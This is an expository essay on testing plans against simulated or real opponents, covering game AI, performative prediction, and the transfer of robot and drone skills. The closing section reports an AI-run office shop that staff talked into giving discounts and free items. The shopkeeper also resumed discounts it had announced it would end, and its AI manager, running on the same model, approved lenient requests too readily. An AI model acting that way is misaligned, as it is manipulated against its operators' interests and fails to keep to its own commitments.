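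Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move is worth 0.05 more. The policy that maximises the formula weights each move by *τ* × exp(value/*λ*). With *λ* = 0.1, it picks the rarer move about 15% of the time, so it still plays much like a person. With *λ* = 0.01, it picks that move 94% of the time.

No single *λ* suits everyone, since some people play by habit and others calculate. To predict each player's moves, the program Diplodocus therefore draws a value for that player from a range. It predicts fairly human behaviour from others, but uses a low value for its own move so that it aims for the best score. On the first turn it uses higher values, which makes its openings more like human ones.

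Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or program, who played at least five games.

| Program | Practice | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with the human penalty | 27% | 1 |
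| Diplodocus-Low | Same, but some players had a much weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a network that imitates people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot could be chance. A larger test against a mixed group of programs gives better evidence for the second gap. In that test, the Diplodocus versions scored 28% and 29%, and BRBot scored 18%.

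BRBot had practised against an imitation of human players and found the best reply to it. Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. The imitation blunders more often than people do, so a program can learn to rely on blunders that human opponents don't make. The best reply can also fit the imitation's other quirks too closely. Diplodocus's practice opponents keep human habits but avoid many of the blunders.

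### Negotiating in words

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate privately between turns and don't have to keep their promises. Self-play from scratch would not work here because two copies inventing a language together have no reason to arrive at English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). It combines a language model with a planner trained by self-play, with the penalty for departing from human play.

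Cicero's developers had records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included messages. During a game, Cicero predicts what each player will do from the board and the conversation so far. It chooses a move for itself and a desirable, plausible move for the person it is addressing, and the language model writes a message to fit both. Filters then discard messages that make no sense, contradict the plan or would harm Cicero strategically.

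Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 without the other players knowing it was a program. Its average score was more than double theirs, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It also finished first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, according to Gizmodo.

These results show that self-play anchored to human records can transfer to a contest with alliances, promises and betrayal, but not that Cicero was an unusually good negotiator. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero wins most games but concluded that humans were still better at communication and persuasion. Some of its success may therefore owe more to good tactics than to persuasion. Because Cicero played anonymously, the league games also don't show how people would treat an ally they knew to be a machine, or what they could do after studying its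 habits.

### Language models as wargame players

Cicero's developers had records of more than a hundred thousand games played on the same map. Someone planning for an international crisis has no comparable records, so they may be tempted to ask a general-purpose language model to play the officials on the other side.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared language models with human experts in a wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Each team had two moves and 21 possible actions. The simulated and human teams agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest. These differences varied by model.

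The team's aggressiveness and the number of actions it took also depended on whether the researchers had the model write a discussion between the team's members or asked it directly for the team's decision. The discussions contained little real interaction between members. Telling the model about the players' backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the effects of those traits.

Agreement on half the actions is of limited use to a planner, who can't tell which half without results from human players. The insensitivity to background is also a problem if the plan's success depends on whether the opposing commander is cautious or reckless. A planner can at least repeat the simulation with several models and both formats. If the plan works in only some of these versions, its apparent success depends on how the planner set up the simulation.

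Language models have improved greatly since that study, and newer ones may match experts more closely. But a stronger player doesn't necessarily play more like people do, as the self-taught Go network showed.

Ankit Maloo's *Experts Have World Models. LLMs Have Word Models* argues that language models are easy to read as opponents in negotiation and other adversarial work. He says training rewards them for sounding reasonable and accommodating, so they take bluffs at face value and fail to notice when someone is testing them. He offers no experiment, and his claim that models can't notice this seems too strong, since a model can read every earlier message in a negotiation. Still, a plan might succeed in rehearsal only because the simulated opponent was too polite, so it is worth checking whether the plan still works if the opponent breaks an agreement or refuses to answer.

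### Patrols against poachers

Wildlife rangers face poachers who hide snares and avoid patrols. A standard security game assumes a perfectly rational attacker who knows how the defender divides the patrols and picks the best target. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) describes PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), a patrol-planning system that instead uses models learned from past poaching. The version in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) also accounts for the uncertainty in each prediction when it plans routes.

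According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), rangers tested PAWS in the field by spending eight months visiting 27 areas that the model had rated as high or low threat. In a separate test in Malaysia, planned patrols found multiple signs of human and animal activity. Such tests can show whether predictions and routes are useful, but not which assumption about poachers protects more animals. That would require running patrols planned against rational poachers and patrols planned from records in similar areas over the same months.

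Poachers also react to patrols. *Game Theory on the Ground* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) found that more patrols in one region reduced poaching there in the next period, but that the poachers moved to neighbouring regions. A model that predicts each region only from its own history would show the reduction as a success but leave out the move to neighbouring regions.

Suppose the records in the two-route game show an attacker who takes N 80% of the time. A defender who trusts them always guards N and loses only 0.4 per attack on average, compared with 4/3 under the equilibrium policy. If the attacker notices and switches to always taking S, the defender loses 2 per attack. Relying on the records therefore leads to smaller losses than the equilibrium policy only if the attacker's habit lasts for more than about 42% of the attacks. A planner needs to estimate how soon opponents will change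 as well as model what they do now.

### Choosing who plays the other side

| Stand-in | Main cost | What it misses | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the player | Computing time | Other people's conventions and aims, and weaknesses that both copies share | Excellent practice scores, then collisions and misread signals with strangers |
| Worst-case opponent | Training a new attacker for each version of the plan | Mistakes the plan could profit from and help that others would give | A plan that is hard to beat but gains little |
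| Model fitted to human records | Collecting enough relevant records | Reactions that the records do not contain | Reliance on blunders that people don't make or habits they drop |
| Real people | Recruitment, pay and time | Rare reactions, and behaviour when much more is at stake | Wide margins of error and results that depend on who took part |

These stand-ins can be combined, as Diplodocus combined copies of the player with human records. In a contest with several parties, a worst-case opponent is a suitable stand-in for those who want the plan to fail, while a model based on records is better for those whose help the plan needs. Treating potential allies as enemies would rule out plans that depend on cooperation.

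Real people are the best final test, but the Diplomacy tournament shows that games against them provide evidence slowly. Fifty games per program were too few to tell whether a score of 27% was really better than one of 23%. With the same amount of luck in each game, it would take about 400 games per program for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. It therefore makes sense to eliminate bad plans using copies and models first, then test the few that remain against people.

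Participants should also resemble the people who will respond to the plan. The Diplomacy organisers paid players by the hour to discourage collusion. This was sensible, but it also removed one reason to try hard. A volunteer playing a finance minister can show that an offer is confusing, but does not have the minister's career at stake.

### Reactions that nobody has recorded

A record of human behaviour contains only reactions to situations that have occurred. In Overcooked, the imitation network learned from games between people, so it had no examples of someone adapting to the odd habits of the program that practised with it. The program therefore could not learn to take advantage of people adapting to it.

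The human penalty limits this problem by discouraging moves that people seldom make. Suppose people almost always choose one move and choose another only once in a million times. With *λ* = 0.1, the rare move would have to be worth about 1.4 more than the common one before the policy used both equally often, but a whole game of Diplomacy is worth at most 1. With *λ* = 0.0001, an advantage of about 0.0014 is enough. A weak penalty therefore lets the planner find unusual moves, but the records contain few or no replies to those moves, so the predicted replies become guesses.

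Carroll and colleagues suggest recording new games between people and the current program, retraining the human model on them, and repeating the process. This works for a kitchen game because people can play it again, but planners cannot apply it to the first use of a new kind of weapon or the collapse of a currency union, because they have only records of partly similar events.

Language models make this gap easy to overlook because they describe how a government would respond to an unprecedented event as fluently as they describe its response to a familiar one. A planner should therefore mark which predicted reactions rest on records of similar cases and which are extrapolations. If the plan depends on an extrapolation, a small trial with real people is more useful than another thousand simulated runs, which would all repeat the same guess.

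## Allowing for predictions that change what people do

A planner's model of other people can become inaccurate once the planner uses it, because people react to the forecast or to the planner's actions. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, wrote a book about this problem in 1928. In one of his examples, Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover that stops once on the way. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off early, but if Moriarty foresees this, Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. *Wrestling with Complexity* (2013), a chapter in a history of game theory, quotes Morgenstern's conclusion that "from so much thinking, there would have come no action".

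Morgenstern thought economic forecasting faced the same difficulty. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he argued that any forecast with enough authority would prove wrong because it would cause economic activity that altered the outcome.

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that makes people act in a way that brings it about. A sound bank can fail because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. A self-defeating forecast has the opposite effect, as when an app reports that a road is clear and drivers fill it. Both are performative predictions, meaning they change what they predict once someone publishes them or acts on them.

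### When a published forecast can come true

Morgenstern's conclusion was too pessimistic. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts, showed that a forecaster can sometimes allow for people's reaction to a forecast and publish one that comes true.

Let *p* be the published forecast of the share of drivers who will queue for fuel, and *f*(*p*) the share who queue after hearing it. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1. If *f* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, then the outcome must equal the forecast for at least one value of *p*, called a fixed point of *f*.

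Suppose people copy what they expect others to do, with *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0.2 then leads 0.32 of drivers to queue. If the forecaster publishes 0.32 next time, 0.392 of drivers queue. Now suppose people instead stay at home when they expect long queues, with *f*(*p*) = 1 − 1.2*p* (or zero where this is negative). If each new forecast is the last outcome, the two sequences run as follows.

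| | Drivers who copy | Drivers who avoid queues |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Second | 0.320 | 0.520 |
| Third | 0.392 | 0.376 |
| Fourth | 0.435 | 0.549 |
| Fifth | 0.461 | 0.341 |
| Fixed point | 0.500 | 0.4545 |

In the first case, each correction multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.6, so the forecasts converge to 0.5. In the second, each correction multiplies it by 1.2, and after about a dozen corrections the forecaster is alternating between predicting that everyone will queue and that nobody will. A correct forecast exists in both cases, but the forecaster can find it by trial and error only if people react weakly enough to the forecasts.

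A more careful forecaster could do better by moving only halfway towards each outcome. With the drivers who avoid queues, this gives forecasts of 0.4, 0.46 and 0.454, the last of which is almost exact. But it helps to know that the reaction is strong and negative, and the forecaster may have to learn this from several bad forecasts.

In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) stresses how much Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the drivers who copy react only half as strongly as expected, *f*(*p*) becomes 0.2 + 0.3*p*. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, the outcome is then 0.35, and the correct forecast would have been 0.286.

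Palacio-Vera's own model contains people who do what they expect others to do and people who do the opposite, and both groups learn from their mistakes. If enough people do the opposite, as when drivers avoid traffic, the forecaster can publish a correct forecast without knowing how many people believe it. If everyone copies, as in a bank run, the forecaster mainly needs credibility, because a forecast that people fully believe comes true even if it would have been wrong had it stayed private.

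Continuity can also fail, so that a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. Suppose the government releases its fuel reserves whenever the forecast is 50% or higher. Nobody then queues, but everyone queues after a lower forecast. No forecast comes true, and a forecaster who copies the last outcome alternates between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold. A planner should therefore look for thresholds, such as a credit rating that triggers a sale or a casualty estimate that triggers an evacuation, before assuming that a small forecast error will have a small effect.

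### Why a stable forecast may still be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this analysis to machine learning, where a model makes separate predictions for many people. Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) for its loss, or error, on a case *Z*. Perdomo and colleagues define two goals:

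- A model *θ*ₛ is performatively stable if it minimises E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)] over all *θ* when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*ₛ). After the model has changed people's behaviour, no other model fits the resulting data better.
- A model *θ*ₒ is performatively optimal if it minimises E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)] over all *θ* when *Z* comes from *D*(*θ*). Here each model faces the behaviour that it would itself cause.

The usual way to look for a stable model is repeated retraining, in which the developers deploy a model, collect new data, fit the next model to that data, and start again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

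*ε* < *γ*/*β*

The sensitivity *ε* is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters. The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. A larger *γ* keeps the best-fitting model from moving far when the data changes a little. The smoothness *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. In the fuel example with squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so the condition is *ε* < 1. It holds for the drivers who copy (*ε* = 0.6) but not for those who avoid queues (*ε* = 1.2).

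When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance by at most *εβ*/*γ*. Perdomo and colleagues give examples in which retraining never converges because the loss isn't strongly convex, because it isn't smooth, or because *ε* is too large. A planner who retrains a model after each failure therefore can't assume the failures will get smaller.

Even if retraining converges, the result may not be the best model. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same formulas can describe a bank with two equally large groups of borrowers. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default if the bank forecast 50% for everybody. A higher forecast means a higher interest rate, which causes more defaults, and a lower forecast has the opposite effect. If this shifts the default rate by a fifth of the forecast's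 distance from 50%, the two kinds of model give these results:

| | Forecast for riskier group | Defaults in riskier group | Forecast for safer group | Defaults in safer group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated and don't match the default rates, but they push the two groups further apart, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. "Optimal" refers only to the bank's error, and the riskier borrowers are worse off under this model because more of them default.

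In this example the stable model is nearly as accurate as the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two are always close if people react weakly and the loss is well behaved. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model has the largest error of any available model, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. The developers would see no sign of this in their data, because the data comes only from behaviour under the current model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber for this reason.

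More recent work shows that accurate forecasts are easier to find than these results suggest, but not necessarily more useful. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast causes an abrupt change in how people react. Calibrated means that events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. In the fuel-reserve example, the forecaster could toss a coin each week to decide whether to publish 49% or 51%. Everyone queues after the first and nobody after the second, so queues average 50%, in line with the forecasts. Yet each forecast misses that week's outcome by about 50 percentage points, and a listener learns nothing useful from it.

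Perdomo proved that calibrated forecasts can even have the largest error possible. Suppose a bank run happens with exactly the probability that a trusted forecaster announces. A forecast of 50% is calibrated, but its expected squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have zero error, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 0%, which saves the bank, to 100%, which ruins it. Anyone who publishes a forecast in such a situation is also choosing an outcome, and should judge the forecast by its consequences as well as its error.

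### The Lucas critique

Perdomo considers the same problem central to the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. Economists had been using models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the relationships in the data depended on people's expectations, which would change when the policy did.

Suppose the unemployment rate is 5% minus half the difference between actual and expected inflation. People have long expected inflation of 2%, so unemployment fell to 4% in years when inflation reached 4%. A model fitted to data from this period correctly shows that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. The government then decides to keep inflation at 4% permanently, and the model predicts that unemployment will stay at 4%. But once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 5% while inflation remains at 4%.

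More data from the old period would not have exposed the mistake, because expectations hardly varied during that time. Similarly, a shop that plans to offer a discount every month will be wrong to rely on a model of how customers respond to occasional discounts, since customers will learn to wait for the next one. Economists responded to Lucas by modelling expectations directly. This helps if they know how people form expectations, but it replaces one assumption about behaviour with another.

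### Stock returns after publication

In financial markets, researchers can measure how much a real advantage shrinks when other people learn of it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 company characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and selling short (betting against) the fifth with the lowest.

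Returns might fall after publication even if nobody read the papers. Researchers try many patterns and publish the ones that look strongest, and some of these are partly luck. McLean and Pontiff therefore compared three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between the end of its data and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication. Any part of the returns that came from luck should disappear as soon as the original data ends, whereas any fall caused by traders acting on the research should come mostly after publication.

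Over the periods the original studies covered, the strategies earned an average of 0.582% a month. This fell by 0.150 percentage points, or 26%, in the gap before publication. After publication, it was 0.337 points, or 58%, below the original level. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that statistical bias could explain, because some traders probably heard about the patterns before publication. The remaining 32 percentage points are then a lower-bound estimate of the effect of publication.

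Several other findings suggest that traders caused this additional fall. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short selling increased in the stocks that the strategies bet against relative to those they bought. Returns also fell less in stocks that are costly or risky to trade. If the original returns had only been compensation for risk, investors would have had no reason to trade them away.

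A rehearsed plan can lose value both because it was chosen as the best of many simulated results, as with the 26%, and because opponents learn, as with the 32%. But about 42% of the original return survived on average, so publication usually weakened an advantage without eliminating it. The cost of exploiting the pattern limited how much traders reacted. A planner can likewise ask what it would take for an opponent to react, since an opponent may know exactly what is coming and still find that preventing it takes too many resources. The averages are not a reliable guide to other fields, because few contests have so many well-funded people looking for small advantages.

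### Election forecasts and turnout

Voters who see a forecast may switch to the candidate who is ahead, switch to the one who is behind, or stay at home because the result seems certain. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies disagree about how strong the first two effects are. A forecaster may therefore not know whether a forecast will help or hurt the leader.

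Forecasts based on the same polls can give people quite different beliefs about how close a race is, depending on whether the forecast gives a vote share or a chance of winning. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) showed 4,151 people projections for an imaginary Senate race. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote, with a margin of error of two points, has about an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% figure expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote on average, while those who saw the 87% figure expected 64.6%.

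A second experiment measured behaviour in a game with 1,171 participants. Each received $15 and joined one of two teams for each of five rounds. Voting cost $1 and improved the team's chance of winning. Members of the winning team gained $2 and members of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw a projected vote share and a probability of victory, which the researchers had generated at random.

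When the probability was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4%, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9%. The projected vote share had no detectable effect. Because the forecasts were random, differences between the players who saw them can't explain the result.

A player interested only in money should have voted if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%, since that vote would turn a $2 loss into a $2 gain. The chance is far lower in all but very close races. Players voted more often than this calculation justified, and in further tests the stated size of the group made no difference. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people rely on a rough sense of whether their vote might matter. A rehearsal with simulated voters who calculate the odds would have wrongly predicted both turnout and its response to the forecast.

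The game involved small sums and no party loyalty, so the percentages may not apply to real elections, where the evidence is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls were released. Telephone messages that described a race as close raised turnout among those who answered. Postcards did not, including in an experiment during the 2010 elections for US state governors that Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) describe in *One in a Million*. Many recipients may never have read the postcards, so it is unclear whether the forecast didn't reach people or didn't affect them.

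Markets can react to a forecast within minutes, even when it is mistaken. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Westwood and colleagues report that a betting market's odds for the Republicans rose above 50% and that US government bond yields jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The timing suggests that the forecast caused these movements, though this is only one episode.

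### Keeping the prediction secret

Keeping a prediction private may not prevent it from changing what people do, because a planner makes predictions in order to act on them. Grunberg and Modigliani took private predictions, unlike public ones, to have no effect on events, which is right as long as nobody acts on them.

The action may change the outcome even if nobody works out why the planner took it. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The borrower never sees the prediction, but the higher payments make default more likely. The bank may later count the default as evidence that its model works.

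Acting on a prediction can also reveal it. Suppose a ministry secretly forecasts a fuel shortage in one week out of ten. It sends extra tankers to the depots in 90% of those weeks, and for routine reasons in 10% of the others. In a hundred weeks, extra tankers appear in nine weeks with a shortage forecast and nine without. A driver who knows this and sees extra tankers can infer a 50% chance that the ministry expects a shortage, up from 10%, and may go and queue for fuel.

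The ministry could hide its forecast better by sending tankers more often in ordinary weeks. If it sent them in 45% of those weeks, the driver's estimate after seeing tankers would be only 18%, but many of the journeys would be unnecessary. To reveal nothing at all, the ministry would have to send tankers equally often whatever it predicted, and then the forecast would no longer affect its decision. A rehearsal that assumes a secret forecast should therefore include either these drawbacks or the opponent's ability to learn about the forecast from the ministry's actions.

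Secrecy works much better when opponents have to commit before they can see the action. A bidder in a sealed auction can use a forecast of rival bids without revealing it the first time, but in later auctions rivals can study the earlier bids. The planner should therefore write down what each opponent can observe and when, and check whether they could still change their decision then.

### Opponents who model the predictor

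Some reactions are regular enough to include in the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues discuss loan applicants who change what they can, such as how many credit lines they hold, to get a better score from a bank's model. If the bank knows how hard these changes are for the applicants, it can calculate how they will respond to each possible model and pick the one that does best after they respond. The applicants act strategically but take the bank's model as given, and the theory explicitly assumes that the same model always produces the same response.

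The assumption fails when an opponent reacts to how the planner makes predictions. In the two-route game, an attack earns 4 on the northern route and 2 on the southern route if the route is unguarded. Suppose the defender has noticed that attackers tend to repeat themselves, and so always guards the route of the last attack. This works until an attacker recognises the rule and alternates between the routes. That attacker never meets the guard and earns an average of 3 per attack, compared with 4/3 against the equilibrium defence.

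The defender can study the new records, conclude that attackers alternate, and guard the other route. An attacker who expects this revision will repeat the last route and again find it unguarded. Each time the defender retrains, the attacker only needs to predict the result. The attacker has no fixed reaction curve for the defender to estimate, because the attacker's response to the same guard depends on what the attacker believes about the defender's method. Holmes and Moriarty faced the same problem. The equilibrium mix would protect the defender here, but most contests have no such safeguard.

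A planner can find out which kind of reaction to expect by rehearsing against two groups of opponents. One group sees only the planner's forecasts or actions. The other also gets a full description of how the planner makes and revises predictions, and time to study it. If both groups react similarly, and continue to do so when the planner repeats a forecast, the planner can estimate their reaction and allow for it. If the informed group does much better, the plan depends on opponents not understanding the method. The planner then needs to estimate how long opponents will take to understand it, or choose a plan that still works once they do.

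## How much skill survives against live opponents

Transfer is how much of the performance in rehearsal carries over to the real contest. The most direct evidence comes from cases where someone rehearsed a policy and then used it against people trying to beat it. A simulator can be wrong about the physical world or about the opponent. Errors about the physical world are usually easier to correct, because measuring air resistance doesn't change it, whereas an opponent who notices the measurement may change.

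### A drone that raced three champions

Drone racing pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a program that races the same kind of aircraft using only onboard sensors and computing.

Swift's control policy first trained alone in a simulator for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. It earned rewards mainly for getting closer to the next gate and keeping that gate in view, and lost points for crashing. Policies trained only in simulation tend to fly badly on real hardware, so the researchers corrected the simulator in four steps.

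1. They flew the policy around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position.
2. They compared this recording with the simulator's predictions and with the drone's own estimates of where it was.
3. They added both sets of errors to the simulator. The errors in the drone's estimates were partly random, so the simulator drew new ones with the same statistical pattern. The errors in predicted acceleration were mostly repeatable, so the simulator found the five most similar recorded moments and applied their correction.
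4. They trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

The recording covered three runs, or about 50 seconds of flight. But Swift needed more real data than that, because the researchers had already fitted the simulator's aerodynamic model to flights on the same track.

In simulated tests with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, three other controllers that had worked in ideal conditions couldn't complete a lap. One of them had trained with random variations in the physics and sensor readings, but this evidently wasn't a substitute for measuring the real errors. Swift's lap times changed by only about 0.02 seconds after a second round of real flights and correction, so the first round had captured nearly everything that mattered on this track.

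Three champion pilots then had a week to practise on the course. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also flew the fastest race, by half a second. Swift won 15 of the 25 races overall, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 15 times in 25 tosses about 21% of the time, so the record puts Swift at the champions' level without establishing that it was better.

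The pilots had little opportunity to exploit Swift's habits. Swift had no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, whereas a human could slow down to protect a lead. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the opponent, four from hitting a gate, and two from being slower. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that Swift could fail if the track looked different from how it looked in training, for example because the lighting had changed. The races therefore show that a physical skill transferred very well, in a contest where the opponent could do little except fly fast or obstruct Swift.

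### Opponents who choose the next shot

Table tennis players have more influence over each other, because each shot determines what the other player has to return. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) tested a robot arm built at Google DeepMind against people it had never played. The robot won 13 of 29 matches. It beat all the beginners and slightly more than half of the intermediate players, but lost every match against the most advanced players.

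The developers trained the robot in simulation on shots recorded from real games, let people play against it, added the new shots to its practice, and repeated the cycle. This made the simulated shots realistic, but they couldn't include shots that nobody had yet played. The robot had trouble with heavy underspin, which skilled players can use repeatedly once they notice that it works. Each match lasted only three games, so opponents had little time to find such weaknesses, and the robot might have done worse over a season.

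Researchers have since turned to humanoid robots. *From Hitter to Player* (2026) separates the motor skill of hitting the ball from the strategy used to win, which suggests testing each in a different way. A ball launcher can show whether a robot returns a fast serve, but testing its strategy requires an opponent who is trying to win.

### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament in which eight teams' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. Heron Systems' program won, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0. A program with a 55% chance of winning each fight would win five in a row only about once in twenty attempts, so the result is reasonable evidence that Heron's program was better than the pilot in that simulator.

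The simulator favoured the program, however. It gave the program the other aircraft's exact position, which a real pilot has to work out from sight and sensors. The fights allowed only guns, and nobody could die in a collision. The program often attacked head-on with guns, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. In the last fight the pilot changed tactics and survived longer, but he still lost.

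DARPA and the Air Force next put AI programs in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A made 21 test flights, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software. The later flights included dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. In April 2024 DARPA announced that the safety pilots hadn't needed to take over during the dogfights, but did not disclose who won.

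These flights show that software trained in simulation can manoeuvre a real fighter safely near another one after a good deal of correction, but not how much of the 5–0 advantage survived. A later DARPA programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, deals with fights beyond visual range, where each side relies on imperfect sensor data. It aims partly to build models that represent this uncertainty and improve as real data comes in.

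### Catching a drone that tries to escape

Unlike a racing gate, a drone that has intruded into restricted airspace may dodge. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained teams of three simulated drones to catch a fourth in a net within ten seconds. One team practiced against an evader that followed a fixed rule for moving away. A second practiced only against the latest version of an evader that was also learning. The third split its practice evenly between the latest version and a pool of earlier ones, meeting the hardest of the earlier ones most often. Gavin and Bronz then ran 10,000 trials of each pairing.

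| Pursuers' practice | Catches against the fixed-rule evader | Against an evader trained by plain self-play | Against an evader trained with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule evader | 65% | 23% | 4% |
| Latest version of a learning evader | 69% | 51% | 23% |
| Pool of past evaders | 88% | 93% | 88% |

The pursuers that had practised against the fixed rule usually crashed when they chased the most agile evader. They scored 4% against it, compared with 65% against their practice opponent, so testing them only against the practice opponent would have been misleading. Pursuers that practised against the pool did much better, scoring 88% against the last evader, but those two sides had trained against each other. A new evader trained only to beat the finished pursuers might still find a weakness, as the attackers did with KataGo.

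Practising against varied opponents was also not enough by itself. Another team practised against a pool of opponents but could command only its speed and direction, while a conventional controller worked out the thrust and rotation. It caught the strongest evader just 18% of the time. Rehearsal can fail even against good opponents if the policy can't make the moves it needs.

Early in the work, the evaders learned to fly close to the arena walls, which the pursuers avoided because they risked leaving the arena. Gavin and Bronz discouraged this with a penalty that applied only to the evader. They also gave neither side a reward for making the other crash. Both choices helped the drones learn to chase and dodge, but a real intruder would use a wall or cause a collision if it helped. The catch rates come from simulation, in an arena without obstacles and with exact information about the target's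 position.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

A shop has much looser rules, because customers can haggle, lie and ask for things that nobody planned to sell. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, tests how well language models run a simulated vending machine. Each task is simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over long runs. Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, then worked with Anthropic on a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop.

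Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to provide dangerous goods, but the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because almost all the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it started offering them again within days.

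Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but this may be partly because the staff who bought from it had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another agent running on the same model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents' shared blind spots. Copies that review each other's decisions therefore have the same limitation as copies that practise against each other.

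The staff found other tricks. One employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name for the manager, and Claudius ended up announcing that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Another proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Few designers of a simulated shop would have thought to include that law.

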